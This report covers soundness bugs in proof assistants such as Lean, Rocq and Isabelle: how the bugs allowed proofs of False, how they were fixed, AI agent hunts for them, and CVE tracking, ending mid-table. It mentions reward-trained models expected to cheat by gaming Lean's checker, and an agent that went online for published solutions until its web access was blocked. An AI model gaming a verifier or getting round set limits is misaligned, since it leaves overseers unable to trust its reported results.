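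The figures are invented, and they leave out two things that pull in opposite directions. The two flaws have to fit together in one proof, as they did in Kumar's, which makes the attack harder than two separate ones. But the programs may also share flaws. If one in five usable flaws in the official kernel is also in nanoda, the chance in the even case rises from 25 per cent to 30:

```
1/2 x (1/5 + 4/5 x 1/2) = 3/10
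```

More checkers help if they are independent. A searcher with an even chance of beating each checker would have a 1 in 32 chance of beating five, but one with a 9 in 10 chance against each would still beat all five 59 per cent of the time. By late November 2026 the arena had 36 entries, including checkers in COBOL, TeX and assembly language. Some are variants of one another, such as con-ron, con-ron-stream and con-agua, or kefir and its web browser version, so fewer than 36 are independent. Fifteen entries rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while nine accepted at least one. The rest declined some tests or crashed. Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers can fix their checkers until they pass, and the tests contain only mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

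Prompt repairs help more than the multiplication suggests, because an attacker needs a flaw in each program at the same time. If each program has a flaw known to the attacker on one day in ten, and the days are unrelated, the attacker can exploit both on only one day in a hundred. Users lose this advantage if they don't update, which is why nanoda accepted the Collatz proof.

### The fixes of August and September 2026

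In the notes on version 4.32.2, the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, promised more hardening, testing and independent checkers. Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August with the twelve kernel changes. Ten of them are numbered higher than the Collatz repair, which suggests that the developers went back over the surrounding code.

The notes list five of the twelve changes as soundness fixes, including those for issues 14484 and 14576, and a sixth as a possible soundness fix. The other six only make the kernel stricter or tidier. Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, blocked three more ways to prove False. The table omits the two July issues.

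| Pull request | What went wrong | Fixed in | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14607 | Some checks for free variables were missing (possible soundness bug) | 4.33.0 | Not comparator users |
| 14609 | A fault in the module system | 4.33.0 | Not comparator users |
| 14613 | The kernel missed universe levels that may turn out to be Prop | 4.33.0 | Comparator users without an external checker |
| 14616 | A user's names could clash with names the kernel invents for nested types | 4.33.0 | Not comparator users |
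| 14806 | The equality test depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | Users without an external checker such as nanoda |
| 14807 | The kernel failed to recognise some propositions | 4.33.1 | Nanoda users as well |
| 14838 | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | 4.33.1 | Users of checkers that run on Lean's own runtime |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three, which he had found with the company's internal models. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (14 September 2026) list the same three fixes again, so adding up the fixes in each release would count them twice. All three bugs need a specially constructed input and don't threaten people who check only their own work.

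The bug behind 14806 came from an optimization in conversion, the kernel's test of whether two terms are equal. To avoid repeating work, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal. If it had found *a* equal to *b*, and *b* equal to *c*, it would later treat *a* and *c* as equal without comparing them. This inference is valid for equality itself, but the kernel's test doesn't recognise every true equality, so without the earlier comparisons with *b*, the kernel could report that *a* and *c* were different. The result of the same test could therefore change depending on what the kernel had compared before.

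The two answers lead to False only if the kernel relies on both. When the kernel accepts an inductive type, it generates a function called a recursor for doing induction on that type. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the false proof made the kernel generate a recursor whose type required an induction hypothesis that its computation rule left out, so every later argument was one place too early. Official versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 all had the bug and repeated the mistake when rechecking the exported proof. After the fix, the kernel stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

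Bug 14807 concerned proof irrelevance, Lean's built-in rule that all proofs of a proposition count as equal. Lean must therefore forbid extracting data from proofs. Otherwise, extracting `true` from one proof and `false` from another proof of the same proposition would make the two values equal. To enforce this ban, the kernel first checks whether a type is a proposition. If that calculation got stuck, the kernel treated the type as not a proposition and skipped the ban, when it should have rejected the term. A second copy of the faulty code elsewhere in the kernel had to be fixed separately.

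The false proof for 14807 also got past nanoda, according to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026). The developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug.

Bug 14838 was in Lean's memory management, not its logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. A proof that created enough references could overflow the 32-bit count, and Lean might then free memory that it was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

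The developers also added defences against bugs they hadn't found. The kernel now checks the recursors it generates, and it won't calculate with numbers larger than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. Lean also now requires a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions can return wrong results in rare cases, which could lead Lean to accept a false proof. The official portable Linux releases had been using GMP 6.1.2.

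Some definitions remain in dispute. During the review of the Collatz repair, Arthur Adjedj raised a related kind of nested type that the repair didn't cover. Nobody knows how to derive False from it, so Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* allows checkers to accept or reject it. In November the official kernel rejected it and nanoda accepted it. The arena had 30 such tests with no correct answer, so two checkers can disagree without either being wrong. As Max and Thomas complain, what counts as valid Lean still depends partly on what the kernel accepts.

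### The March claims after the summer

De Moura's claim about extension layers fits the Collatz bug, since nested inductive types are a convenience the basic theory doesn't need. It fits the later bugs less well. The faulty record of equal terms was an optimization, but it was part of conversion, which the kernel uses constantly. Missing checks on free variables and universe levels are also hard to describe as problems with an extra feature. One could still call all these bugs errors in the implementation rather than the theory, as the postmortem does for the Collatz bug, but that claim is weaker than the one about extensions and doesn't identify which parts of the code to distrust.

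The claim about speed held up for issue 14576. The release notes give no reporting dates for most of the other bugs, so outsiders can't check the claim for those. The text-slicing fault that Trail of Bits reported was outside the kernel. Its memory error was fixed in about three hours, but the mismatch that had produced the contradiction took five days. A quick repair also doesn't shorten the time before a bug is reported. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected by the Collatz bug. If that is right, the bug had been there since before the official release in 2023.

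The claim about independent kernels held in July only because a bug in nanoda had been fixed a week earlier. In August, bug 14807 cast more doubt on it. Nanoda accepted the false proof, and the only checker the developers expected to reject it was lean4lean, which the arena doesn't regard as independent. Even if another kernel would have rejected it, a user who runs one extra checker is protected only by that checker.

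Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening."

Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year of their post, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers will discuss it on Zulip, and it will still take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement. Max expects AI companies to train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and such training tends to produce models that cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found their bugs because somebody asked them to look or while they were cheating in training.

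Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks people will catch the proofs that use them. A false proof has to look normal however it is inspected, and most don't. Lean immediately rejects the bad definition from the Collatz proof when it is written out as ordinary source code, and Lean's editor reports an error when a user tries to inspect it. Programmers could run this test automatically on every definition in a suspicious proof. Kumar's proof is only a rough guide to whether people will catch future ones. Three days passed before Gopinathan's report, but Max and Thomas write that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat, and Kumar wasn't trying very hard to hide it.

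## Contradictions found in Isabelle and the HOL provers

Rocq and Lean build a complete proof and give it to a kernel to check, while Isabelle, HOL4, HOL Light and HOL Zero usually don't keep the proof. All four support higher-order logic (HOL), whose types are simple labels such as "number" or "function from numbers to booleans". HOL has no universe levels, and its types can't contain programs that the kernel would have to run. Isabelle supports other logics too, so people call its version of HOL Isabelle/HOL.

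### Theorems as a protected type

The design comes from LCF, a series of provers that Robin Milner began at Stanford in the early 1970s. Stanford LCF stored its proofs in full, and they easily filled the memory of a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, solved this by discarding each proof step after carrying it out, according to an account by Mike Gordon quoted in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022).

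If the prover forgets the proof, something else has to guarantee that there was one. Milner's answer was an abstract data type. The rest of the program can pass values of such a type around, but only a few listed functions can create them. In an LCF prover the type is `theorem`, and the functions are the rules of the logic:

```
axiom        : name -> theorem
modus_ponens : theorem -> theorem -> theorem
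```

The function `modus_ponens` takes two theorems. If they have the forms "A implies B" and "A", it returns the theorem B, and otherwise it reports an error. ML, the programming language that came out of the project, rejects code that tries to build a `theorem` without calling functions like this one. Tactics have to call them too, so a bug in a tactic can't make it prove something that doesn't follow.

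Supporters expect few kernel bugs from this design because the kernel does so little. HOL Light's kernel fits in one file of fewer than 700 lines. When a user defines a recursive function, a package outside the kernel tries to prove, with the ordinary rules, that some function satisfies the equations. No function satisfies an equation like f(x) = f(x) + 1, so the proof fails and the kernel needs no guard checker. Wiedijk (2014), in *response to Lasse Rempe-Gillen*, wrote that only the HOL systems really have small trusted kernels, and that Coq only claims to have one. But Mark Adams, who wrote HOL Zero, put the kernels of most other LCF-style systems at a few thousand lines.

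The drawback, as Paulson concedes, is that anyone who doubts the kernel gets no certificate to check with an independent program. Makarius Wenzel, who has long maintained Isabelle, keeps asking for an independent HOL checker, preferably written in a different programming language from Isabelle's. He would first like all developers of HOL provers to agree on what the logic is. Isabelle can record proofs on request, and Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf's *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) describes a checker for these records. They verified the checker in Isabelle, so anyone using it still has to trust Isabelle a little.

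### Definitions get around the protection

The abstract type guarantees that every theorem follows from the axioms and definitions, but not that the definitions make sense. Each definition adds an equation without proof. If the prover accepts a bad definition, users can derive False even when the inference rules work correctly.

*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history by Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, mentions that constant definitions could introduce inconsistencies in an early version of Gordon's HOL. The standard example of how this can happen uses a type variable `A`, which stands for any type:

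```
small : bool := any two members of A are equal
```

`small` is True if `A` is a type with one member and False if `A` is the type of booleans. But the type of `small` doesn't mention `A`, so both cases concern the same constant, and True equals False. A prover can prevent this by requiring every type variable in a definition to also appear in the constant's type.

Isabelle allows ad hoc overloading, in which one constant has separate definitions for different types. For example, zero can mean one thing for integers and another for matrices. This makes it harder to check that definitions are consistent. Wenzel worked out the theory in 1997 and, to stay within Gordon's HOL, ruled out interleaving overloaded definitions with type definitions. In 2006 Steven Obua found that Isabelle still accepted overloaded definitions that led to inconsistencies. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu later examined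 overloading again.

### A type and a constant that define each other

Kunčar and Popescu published their contradiction in 2015. In simplified notation it takes three lines:

```
c : A                (declared for every type A, with no value yet)
T := {True, c}       (a new type; here c is a boolean)
c : bool := some two members of T differ
```

If `c` is True, then `T` contains only True, so no two of its members differ and `c` is False. If `c` is False, then `T` contains both True and False, which differ, so `c` is True. This contradiction has the same form as the liar paradox, but it uses the size of a type instead of a sentence that refers to itself.

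Each line looks fine on its own. HOL requires every type to have at least one member, and `T` contains True whatever `c` turns out to be. The contradiction depends on declaring `c` in the first line but not defining it until the last. In a HOL prover without overloading, a constant is defined when the user introduces it, so `T` could not refer to a constant that is later defined using `T`.

Isabelle checked for circular definitions but missed those that ran through a type. Kunčar and Popescu's repair also records what types depend on. The definition of `T` mentions `c` and the definition of `c` mentions `T`, so each depends on the other, and the prover rejects the last line as circular. Isabelle has since adopted a check of this kind.

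Besides circular definitions, the checker has to exclude chains of definitions that go on forever without returning to their starting point. These can arise because an overloaded definition can refer to the same constant at another type. A definition for lists of `A` may safely use the constant at `A`, since the types get simpler at each step. If it used the constant at lists of lists of `A`, the types would grow at each step and the chain would never end.

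If every chain of dependencies ends, one can prove consistency from the bottom up. The proof first gives a meaning to the types and constants that depend on nothing, then to those that depend only on these, and so on. The result is a model, a mathematical structure in which every definition holds. False doesn't hold in the model, so no sequence of valid steps can prove it.

Kunčar and Popescu made their argument on paper, and Johannes Åman Pohjola and Arve Gengelbach later verified a version of it by machine. Their *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) confirmed the new construction and, "on rare occasions", had to fix it. *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021) showed that symbols independent of a new definition can keep their earlier meaning. These results concern the logic, so they don't rule out mistakes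 in the ML code that implements the check.

### Whether it was a bug

Isabelle's developers disagreed about how serious this was. Ken Kubota, who wrote the prover R0, collected many of their statements in a message to the Isabelle mailing list. In September 2015 Nipkow wrote that the problem "concerns and endangers the very core of what we are doing". He was exasperated that a solution, with code, had been available for a year, and said that certification agencies had begun to worry. Wenzel responded more calmly, writing in December 2016 that no LCF-style prover had ever been 100 per cent correct, and that anyone whose work depended on that assumption should rethink it.

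According to Kubota, Paulson denied that the flaw was an inconsistency. Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, summarized Paulson's position as saying that users should take responsibility for their definitions. This view has some merit, because a definition is part of a theorem's meaning and no kernel can protect a user who defines the wrong thing. Anyone who reads the three lines above in order will also see that they are circular.

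But in a large library, one person may declare the constant, another may define the type years later, and a third may supply the value, in three files that nobody reads side by side. Isabelle had a check for circular definitions, so users could reasonably expect it to find this one. The contradiction is a proof of False in the strict sense because it needs no declared axiom or unsafe option.

Kubota agreed that it was a flaw in the logical kernel but considered the repair only preliminary. He would prefer a logic whose notation makes such definitions impossible to write over a prover that tracks dependencies in the background, and he says R0 is such a logic. Adopting one would have required Isabelle's users to give up or rewrite a good deal, whereas the extra check did not affect ordinary developments.

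### Trusting the programming language

An LCF kernel depends on its programming language to protect its theorems. HOL Light runs in OCaml, and older versions of OCaml let programs change strings in place. Since HOL Light identifies constants by name, a user could prove a harmless theorem and then change the name of a constant in it. The theorem would then refer to a different constant, without any rule of inference having been used. OCaml also has functions that deliberately bypass its type system.

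Carneiro compared the attitude to these tricks with Paulson's attitude to definitions, as both rely on users taking care not to exploit the bugs they know about. Kubota defended the distinction between the tricks and flaws in the logic. He argued that an author knows whether he is using normal proof commands or a hack, and a reader can easily spot the hack in the script, whereas an honest user can run into a flaw in the logic without knowing it. That was a fair answer in 2016, when people wrote the scripts themselves and others might read them. Lean's users had much the same argument in January 2026 over Hanson's malformed number.

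Isabelle checks proofs in parallel, so one thread can rely on a theorem, called a promise, that another thread has yet to prove. According to an anecdote that circulates among users, the first version of this feature let them prove False by fulfilling a promise with a proof that relied on the same promise.

The best protection so far is to verify the implementation as well as the logic. In 2014, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved in *HOL with Definitions* that the logic of HOL Light's kernel is sound, including its rules for definitions, which an earlier proof by John Harrison had left out. They also produced a working kernel in CakeML, a language related to ML, and proved that it follows those rules. These proofs don't cover the OCaml program that HOL Light's users run, or Isabelle, whose definitions are more powerful. Ramana Kumar, the first author, later published the Collatz "disproof".

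### A reward for flaws, including misleading output

Adams designed HOL Zero, a HOL prover, to resist as many of these attacks as possible. In a 2012 mailing-list thread started by Matthias Schmalz, he said that he pays $100 to anyone who finds a new vulnerability related to unsoundness, and that the project's website lists every one found so far, including those he found himself. He warned that some weaknesses will remain as long as users can type ML commands at the prompt.

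Rocq's list of critical bugs mostly describes mistakes in the kernel. Adams looked at a wider range of weaknesses, including faults in printing. A prover can have a perfect kernel and still convince its user of something false by displaying a theorem wrongly. Suppose that a prover allows any text as the name of a constant, and somebody introduces this one:

```
"0 = 1" : bool := True
```

If a user defines a constant named `0 = 1` as True, the kernel can correctly prove it, and the prover then displays the theorem as `0 = 1`. Rute's redefinition of the plus sign in Lean is similarly misleading, but it relies on the user changing the notation rather than on the printer failing to mark an odd name.

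*Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) named this weakness after the computer scientist Randy Pollack. The test is whether a prover can correctly read back the formulas it prints. The prover in the example fails because it would read `0 = 1` as a statement about two numbers. Wiedijk found that many provers failed the test, and argued that a small change to the printing code would let them pass. The test can't catch everything, since a prover that printed True as False and read False as True would pass.

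*HOL Zero's Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency* (Adams, 2016) explains how HOL Zero avoids Pollack-inconsistency, partly by printing type annotations wherever a formula would otherwise be ambiguous. Kubota's R0 goes further. It prints whole proofs, reads them back, prints them again and stops if the two printed versions differ.

Few experts will spend weeks on a kernel for a $100 reward, and HOL Zero has far fewer users than Isabelle or HOL Light, so a lack of new claims would be weak evidence that it is sound. The reward still invites outsiders to report flaws, and the public list records what they find. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams proposed a more thorough check for important theorems, in which independent auditors examine a finished formal proof. One of his examples was Flyspeck, the formal proof of Thomas Hales's theorem about the densest way to stack spheres. He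 complained that the field had no accepted process for such checks and seemed little concerned about it.

### Paulson's case against large kernels

In July 2026, after the Collatz "disproof", Paulson asked on his blog Machine Logic why type-theory systems need so much code in their kernels, where all of it has to be correct. He admitted that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He suspects that stored proofs are the cause, because only systems that keep proofs seem to need so much in the kernel.

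Lean stores its proofs, which would be enormous if every recursive function and every calculation had to be justified by elementary steps. Putting recursion and evaluation into the kernel keeps them short. An LCF prover discards the steps, so a long justification takes time but hardly any memory, and the prover can leave the complicated parts to untrusted packages outside the kernel.

Paulson had already attacked stored proofs that spring. In Lean and Rocq, Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, argued, all proofs of a proposition count as equal, so it is "nuts" to spend tens of megabytes on terms that carry no information. (In Rocq this is true of SProp, but for ordinary propositions it requires an axiom.)

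The Collatz bug supports his argument about kernels, because it was in the kernel's translation of nested inductive types. In Isabelle/HOL, a package constructs such types from simpler ones and has to prove each step, so the same oversight would most likely have caused a proof to fail. Rocq's record also supports it, since more than half of the fixed bugs on its list concern evaluators, universes or built-in projections, which HOL Light's kernel doesn't have.

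In online discussions of the two posts, some users of type-theory systems said they want proofs to contain programs that run, so the kernel has to handle recursion and evaluation. Others answered that Isabelle also turns definitions into programs, without storing proofs. A Lean user objected that Paulson exaggerates the size of the terms, since a Lean proof refers to earlier theorems instead of containing them in full. Another commenter observed that every prover needs some component to do this logical work, whether or not it is called the kernel.

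The last objection misses the difference between code that does work and code that must be trusted. An Isabelle package can be long and buggy without making the system unsound, because the kernel checks every theorem it produces. The better reply is that stored proofs let other people look for the kernel's mistakes, as Lean's users do with nanoda. If an LCF kernel accepts a false theorem while proof recording is off, only the theorem remains, and a sceptic has to rerun the whole development elsewhere.

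Paulson has more faith in readers than in either arrangement. He wants proof scripts that a mathematician can follow without trusting any software, partly because a proof that takes an unexpected course can reveal a wrong definition. In 2022 he wrote that it "smacks of paranoia" to design a proof assistant to withstand a dishonest contractor who hides gaps in a verified operating system, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on screen.

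## Hunts carried out with language models

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to search Rocq and Lean for soundness bugs. He ran it as a team of agents, copies of the model that can run programs and act on the results, and gave them lists of past bugs and tips from experts. In about 72 hours of compute they produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. They also reported three other bugs in Rocq and four in Lean, but did not derive False from them.

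Stérin's agents produced 17 results, roughly one for every four hours of compute. Coq's list of critical bugs records about five repairs a year for versions 8.10 to 8.20, and the often-quoted estimate is one a year. The comparison favors the model, because Coq's developers were mostly doing other work while the agents only looked for bugs. Still, the agents' seven proofs of False exceed the developers' recent yearly average.

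### The set-up

The hunt reused a set-up that Stérin had tried on ordinary proofs a month earlier. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, Stérin (2026) reported that the model had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq development about busy beaver numbers, which measure how long very small computing machines can run before they stop. The model worked on a virtual machine with the Rocq and Lean compilers installed, but no special instruction files or add-ons. It could submit an attempt, read the error message and try again without waiting for a person. Stérin was impressed that it still made progress after tens of hours.

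When somebody asked about the cost, Stérin had Claude analyse the log of the busy beaver run. Claude counted 949 requests and estimated that they cost about $234 at standard prices, though Stérin wasn't sure the figures were right. If the bug hunt cost a similar amount, other people could afford to repeat it.

Stérin had to block the model's access to the web. In early runs, it had gone online when it got stuck on the two lemmas it couldn't prove, and the solution was published there. Snir Broshi, a participant in the thread, objected that the model had probably seen that solution in training. Stérin agreed that this was likely, but said that only four of the 258 proofs matched the originals, that those four were trivial, and that the solutions to his other test problems had never been online.

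Memorized answers are less of a concern in a bug hunt. If the current version of a checker accepts a model's proof of False, the model can't simply have copied one that the developers have already blocked. It might have copied an open report, or adapted an old trick to code that nobody had tried it on. Adapting old tricks is a good way to find bugs, and the lists of past bugs would have helped the model do it.

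### Confirming the finds

A claimed proof of False is unusually easy to confirm, because anyone can run the script on the affected version and read the assumption report. For two of the Rocq finds, issues 21682 and 21683, VulnCheck reports that the proof needs no axioms, plugins or unsafe options, and that `Print Assumptions` describes the result as "closed under the global context", meaning that the theorem has no assumptions. Rocq's developers accepted both reports and changed the kernel. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* and *CVE-2026-72705* link to public demonstrations for both issues.

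Few people would rely on nanoda or lean4lean alone, so a false proof that only nanoda accepts does no damage as long as the official kernel rejects it. But it does make nanoda less reliable as a second check, as Ramana Kumar's Collatz "disproof" showed in July.

### Issue 21682: a parameter that only seemed constant

This bug in Rocq's guard checker arose when a user defined one recursive function inside another. Here is a harmless example in simplified notation:

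```
F 0       := 0
F (suc m) := g m 5
  where g x 0       := F x
        g x (suc k) := g x k
```

`F` pattern-matches on a number and passes the smaller number `m` to a helper, `g`. The helper counts down from 5 and then calls `F x`. This is safe only if `x` is smaller than `F`'s original argument. It is, because `g` passes `x` unchanged every time it calls itself, so `x` is always `m`. A parameter like `x` is called uniform. Recognising uniform parameters lets the guard checker accept definitions it would otherwise have to reject.

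To find them, the checker looked at each helper's calls to itself and noted which parameters changed. That works for a single helper. With two helpers that call each other, it misses the calls that matter:

```
F 0       := 0
F (suc m) := g m 1
  where g x 0       := 0
        g x (suc k) := h (suc x) k
        h x 0       := suc (F x)
        h x (suc k) := g x k
```

Neither `g` nor `h` calls itself, so the checker found no call in which `x` changed and treated `x` as uniform in both. But `g` adds 1 to `x` when it calls `h`.

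The mistake then spreads through the rest of the termination check as follows:

1. `F` is given `suc m` and calls `g` with `m`. The checker correctly records that `m` is smaller than `suc m`.
2. Since it believes that `x` never changes, it carries this record over to `x` everywhere in `g` and `h`.
3. In `h` it finds the call `F x`. According to the record, `x` is smaller than the number `F` started with, so the checker allows the call.
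4. By the time `h` runs, `x` is really `suc m`, the very number `F` started with.

The two helpers do terminate on their own account, because `k` shrinks at every call. It is `F` that goes round forever. Starting from 1, the computation runs like this:

```
F 1 = g 0 1 = h 1 0 = suc (F 1)
```

So `F 1` is a natural number equal to its own successor. An easy induction shows that no such number exists, and this contradiction proves False. The kernel can check that the two sides of the equation agree by unfolding the definition once, without finishing the computation of `F 1`, which would never terminate.

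Few people would write such a definition by accident, since it requires two mutually recursive helpers inside a third function, with a parameter that grows only when one helper calls the other. But a methodical reader of the code might think of it after noticing that the search for uniform parameters examined self-calls and asking what happened to the other calls.

### Issue 21683 and the repair

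Issue 21683 concerned recursive functions that pass themselves as arguments to other functions, which may then call them on any value. If the receiving function is an ordinary definition, Rocq's guard checker unfolds the definition, finds the dangerous call and rejects it. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint*, the checker didn't follow such calls when the receiving function was recursive.

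Functions in Rocq can return types as well as numbers, so a user could define a type by a recursion that never ends. The demonstration produces a type that equals its own negation. From there False is very close:

```
B = (B -> False)
w : B -> False := fun b => b b
oops : False := w w
```

Since the two types are equal, `w` also belongs to `B` and can take itself as its argument. The positivity rule blocks this self-application for inductive types, but there is no inductive definition here for it to reject, so only the guard checker can stop the proof.

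VulnCheck's advisory lists no earliest affected version, so apparently nobody has established when the fault appeared. It may be much older than issue 21682.

Yann Leray repaired both faults in pull request 21684. Judging by its number, he opened it directly after the two reports. Rocq's changelog describes the change as a correction to how the kernel detects and treats uniform arguments of nested recursive functions, and lists a third report, issue 21701, as fixed by it. That issue has a higher number than the pull request, so it was filed after Leray opened the pull request. The changelog doesn't name who reported the three issues.

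The repair reached users in version 9.2.0, also in March 2026. It is the only change marked as a fix in the kernel section of that version's changelog. Even if Stérin also found issue 21701, the repair accounts for only three of his seven proofs of False, so most of them probably had to wait for a later version.

Rocq's announcement of 9.2.0 lists more than a dozen highlights, including automatic names for goals and a new way of printing identifiers. None of them mentions that the release fixes a bug that allowed users to prove False, so users could easily have missed the fix.

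### False alarms and missed exploits

The model seldom reported a contradiction that wasn't there, because Stérin's agents could run the checker themselves and Rocq immediately rejected failed attempts. When a model flags a suspicious line in ordinary software, maintainers can lose a lot of time working out whether it matters. With Rocq, false alarms can still occur when the model overlooks an axiom or an unsafe option, but the assumption report catches most of them.

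The model's most common mistake was to dismiss as harmless a bug that experts later exploited. No program can confirm that a bug is harmless. After one attempt to derive False fails, another may still succeed with an idea from elsewhere, as when Gaëtan Gilbert had to rework Hurkens' paradox to exploit a confusion between two universe levels. People also make this mistake. Coq's list seems to contain one bug twice, once with a proof of False and once among those that may not have been exploitable.

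This means developers should check a model's claim to have proved False immediately, but give very little weight to its reassurances. It also means the hunt found more than the ten proofs of False suggest.

One of the Lean bugs looks harmless in practice, because triggering it takes a structure (Lean's name for a record type) with more than four billion fields. The kernel refers to fields by number, and it cut those numbers down to 32 bits, so it treated field 2^32 (4,294,967,296) as field 0. If one held the value 0 and the other the value 1, a user could presumably prove 0 = 1. Coq's bug with more than 256 constructors worked in much the same way but was easier to trigger, since a type with 257 constructors fits in a short file.

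Few computers today could hold the definition of a Lean structure with 2^32 fields. If Lean needs 50 bytes to store each field's name and type, a modest guess, the definition alone would take up more than 200 GB of memory before the kernel checked any of it. But memory limits are a weak safeguard, since whether they prevent an attack depends on the hardware and on how cleverly the attacker saves space. An overflow of Lean's 32-bit reference counter, which the developers fixed in August, took only 18 GB of free memory to trigger.

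### How much of this was the model's doing?

Rocq accepted the proofs of False, so it was unsound regardless of how they were found, and no control group is needed to show this. The experiment provides much weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 is good at finding soundness bugs.

The model had expert help. Someone who knows a kernel well can often name the part they trust least, and that tip may be most of the work of finding a bug. Even an outsider could have guessed that Rocq's guard checker was worth searching, because the developers had repaired four faults in it for version 9.1, half a year earlier. Issues 21682 and 21683 were both in the guard checker. Stérin also steered the runs himself, and another person might have stopped the agents earlier or sent them somewhere less fruitful.

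Nobody gave experts the same tips and the same three days to work without a model, so it is unknown how many bugs they would have found. It would also help to know what the model finds without tips. One could test that by counting how many known bugs it rediscovers in an old version of Rocq, but its training data probably included descriptions of those bugs. The same objection applies to the busy beaver proofs.

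The difference between seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel isn't a fair comparison of the two systems, because the experts' tips for Rocq were more precise and Lean has no counterpart to Rocq's list of past bugs. The kernels also do different jobs. Lean translates recursive definitions into a more basic form before they reach the kernel, so its kernel has no guard checker that could contain bugs like these two. This is an advantage for Lean, though it moves the difficulty elsewhere, for example into the treatment of nested inductive types.

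In July 2026, the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That fix and the one for Kumar's bug were the first of eight soundness fixes they had listed by the end of August. At least some of the eight bugs, including the Collatz bug and the faulty record of equal terms, were already in the kernel in March, when Stérin's agents searched it and found none.

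Several things could explain the difference. The models used in the summer were newer, and OpenAI's were internal ones that outsiders can't test. The people using them may also have spent more time or known better where to look. Joachim Breitner suggests in the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that strong enough models had only just appeared, which fits the dates. The way to check would be to rerun Opus 4.6 on the same code with better tips, but nobody seems to have done this.

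A proof of False establishes that a bug exists, but a hunt that finds nothing is evidence only about the model, tips and hours it used. In Lean's case, the negative result was out of date within five months.

### The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Trail of Bits found its contradiction by accident while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review skill (a reusable set of instructions for a model). The fault was in Lean's text-slicing function, `String.Pos.Raw.extract`. As a joke, the firm used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The joke was topical because Anthropic had recently announced a complete formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

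The firm asked for a single byte far beyond the end of the text "a truly marvelous proof", and combined the two conflicting answers:

```
slice = ""                          (the kernel's own evaluation)
slice = "a truly marvelous proof"   (the compiled code)
```

The kernel never computed the second line itself, because the proof used `native_decide`, a tactic for statements that a program can test. The tactic compiles the test, runs it and, if the test passes, adds an axiom stating the result. The kernel accepts this axiom without proof, as it does any other. Its own steps were all correct, and the error was in the compiled code behind the axiom. This is why Trail of Bits insist that they did not find a soundness bug in the kernel.

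Someone who looked only at Lean's editor would have seen blue check marks beside the theorem. The firm advises users to follow Lean's guidance on validating a proof and to use `native_decide` with care. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in the first release candidate of 4.34.0.

Compiled code and the runtime that supports it are a natural place for more of these finds. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author ran a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, on large amounts of generated input and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The proof about zlib was correct but didn't cover the runtime. A runtime fault isn't a kernel bug, but Lean's kernel runs on the same runtime, and the overflowing reference counter showed that a memory error can lead to a proof of False.

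### Agda, Isabelle and Rocq 9.3

Stérin's experiment remains the only hunt on Rocq whose set-up and results are both public. For Rocq 9.3, the nearest thing is *Fix de Bruijn index bug in inductive_of_mutfix.find_ind*, a repair that JasonGross (2026) proposed in June with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The fault made the guard checker fail on some valid definitions, which is a completeness bug and can't be used to prove False.

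Agda may also have had a hunt, given the cluster of consistency issues closed in version 2.9.0, but it is unknown whether anyone used a language model to find them. There doesn't seem to be a published hunt of this kind for Isabelle, so its sparse record in 2026 can't be compared with the fuller ones of Rocq and Lean.

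## Security advisories and CVE numbers for soundness bugs

Security researchers track flaws in ordinary software with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. Each number consists of a year and a serial number and refers to one flaw, so developers, Linux distributors and users can be sure they mean the same one. Its record describes the flaw, lists the affected versions, credits people and usually gives a severity score from 0 to 10. In August 2026, seven bugs in Rocq and Lean received CVE records. Before that, people looked up such bugs mainly in the projects' own lists, trackers and release notes.

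### From one advisory to seven records

On 2 August, five days after Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug, the security researcher Jonathan Brossard posted an advisory about it to oss-security, a public mailing list for flaws in open-source software. His demonstration proved 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0 without axioms, at the strictest checking level. Lean's own replay tool also accepted the proof. Brossard complained that Lean had no security policy and asked for a CVE number.

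VulnCheck, a company authorised to issue CVE numbers, reserved one on 10 August and published the record on 20 August, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026). It published the other six on 24 August.

| CVE number | System | Original issue | Finder | Affected versions in the record | Score | Fix in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
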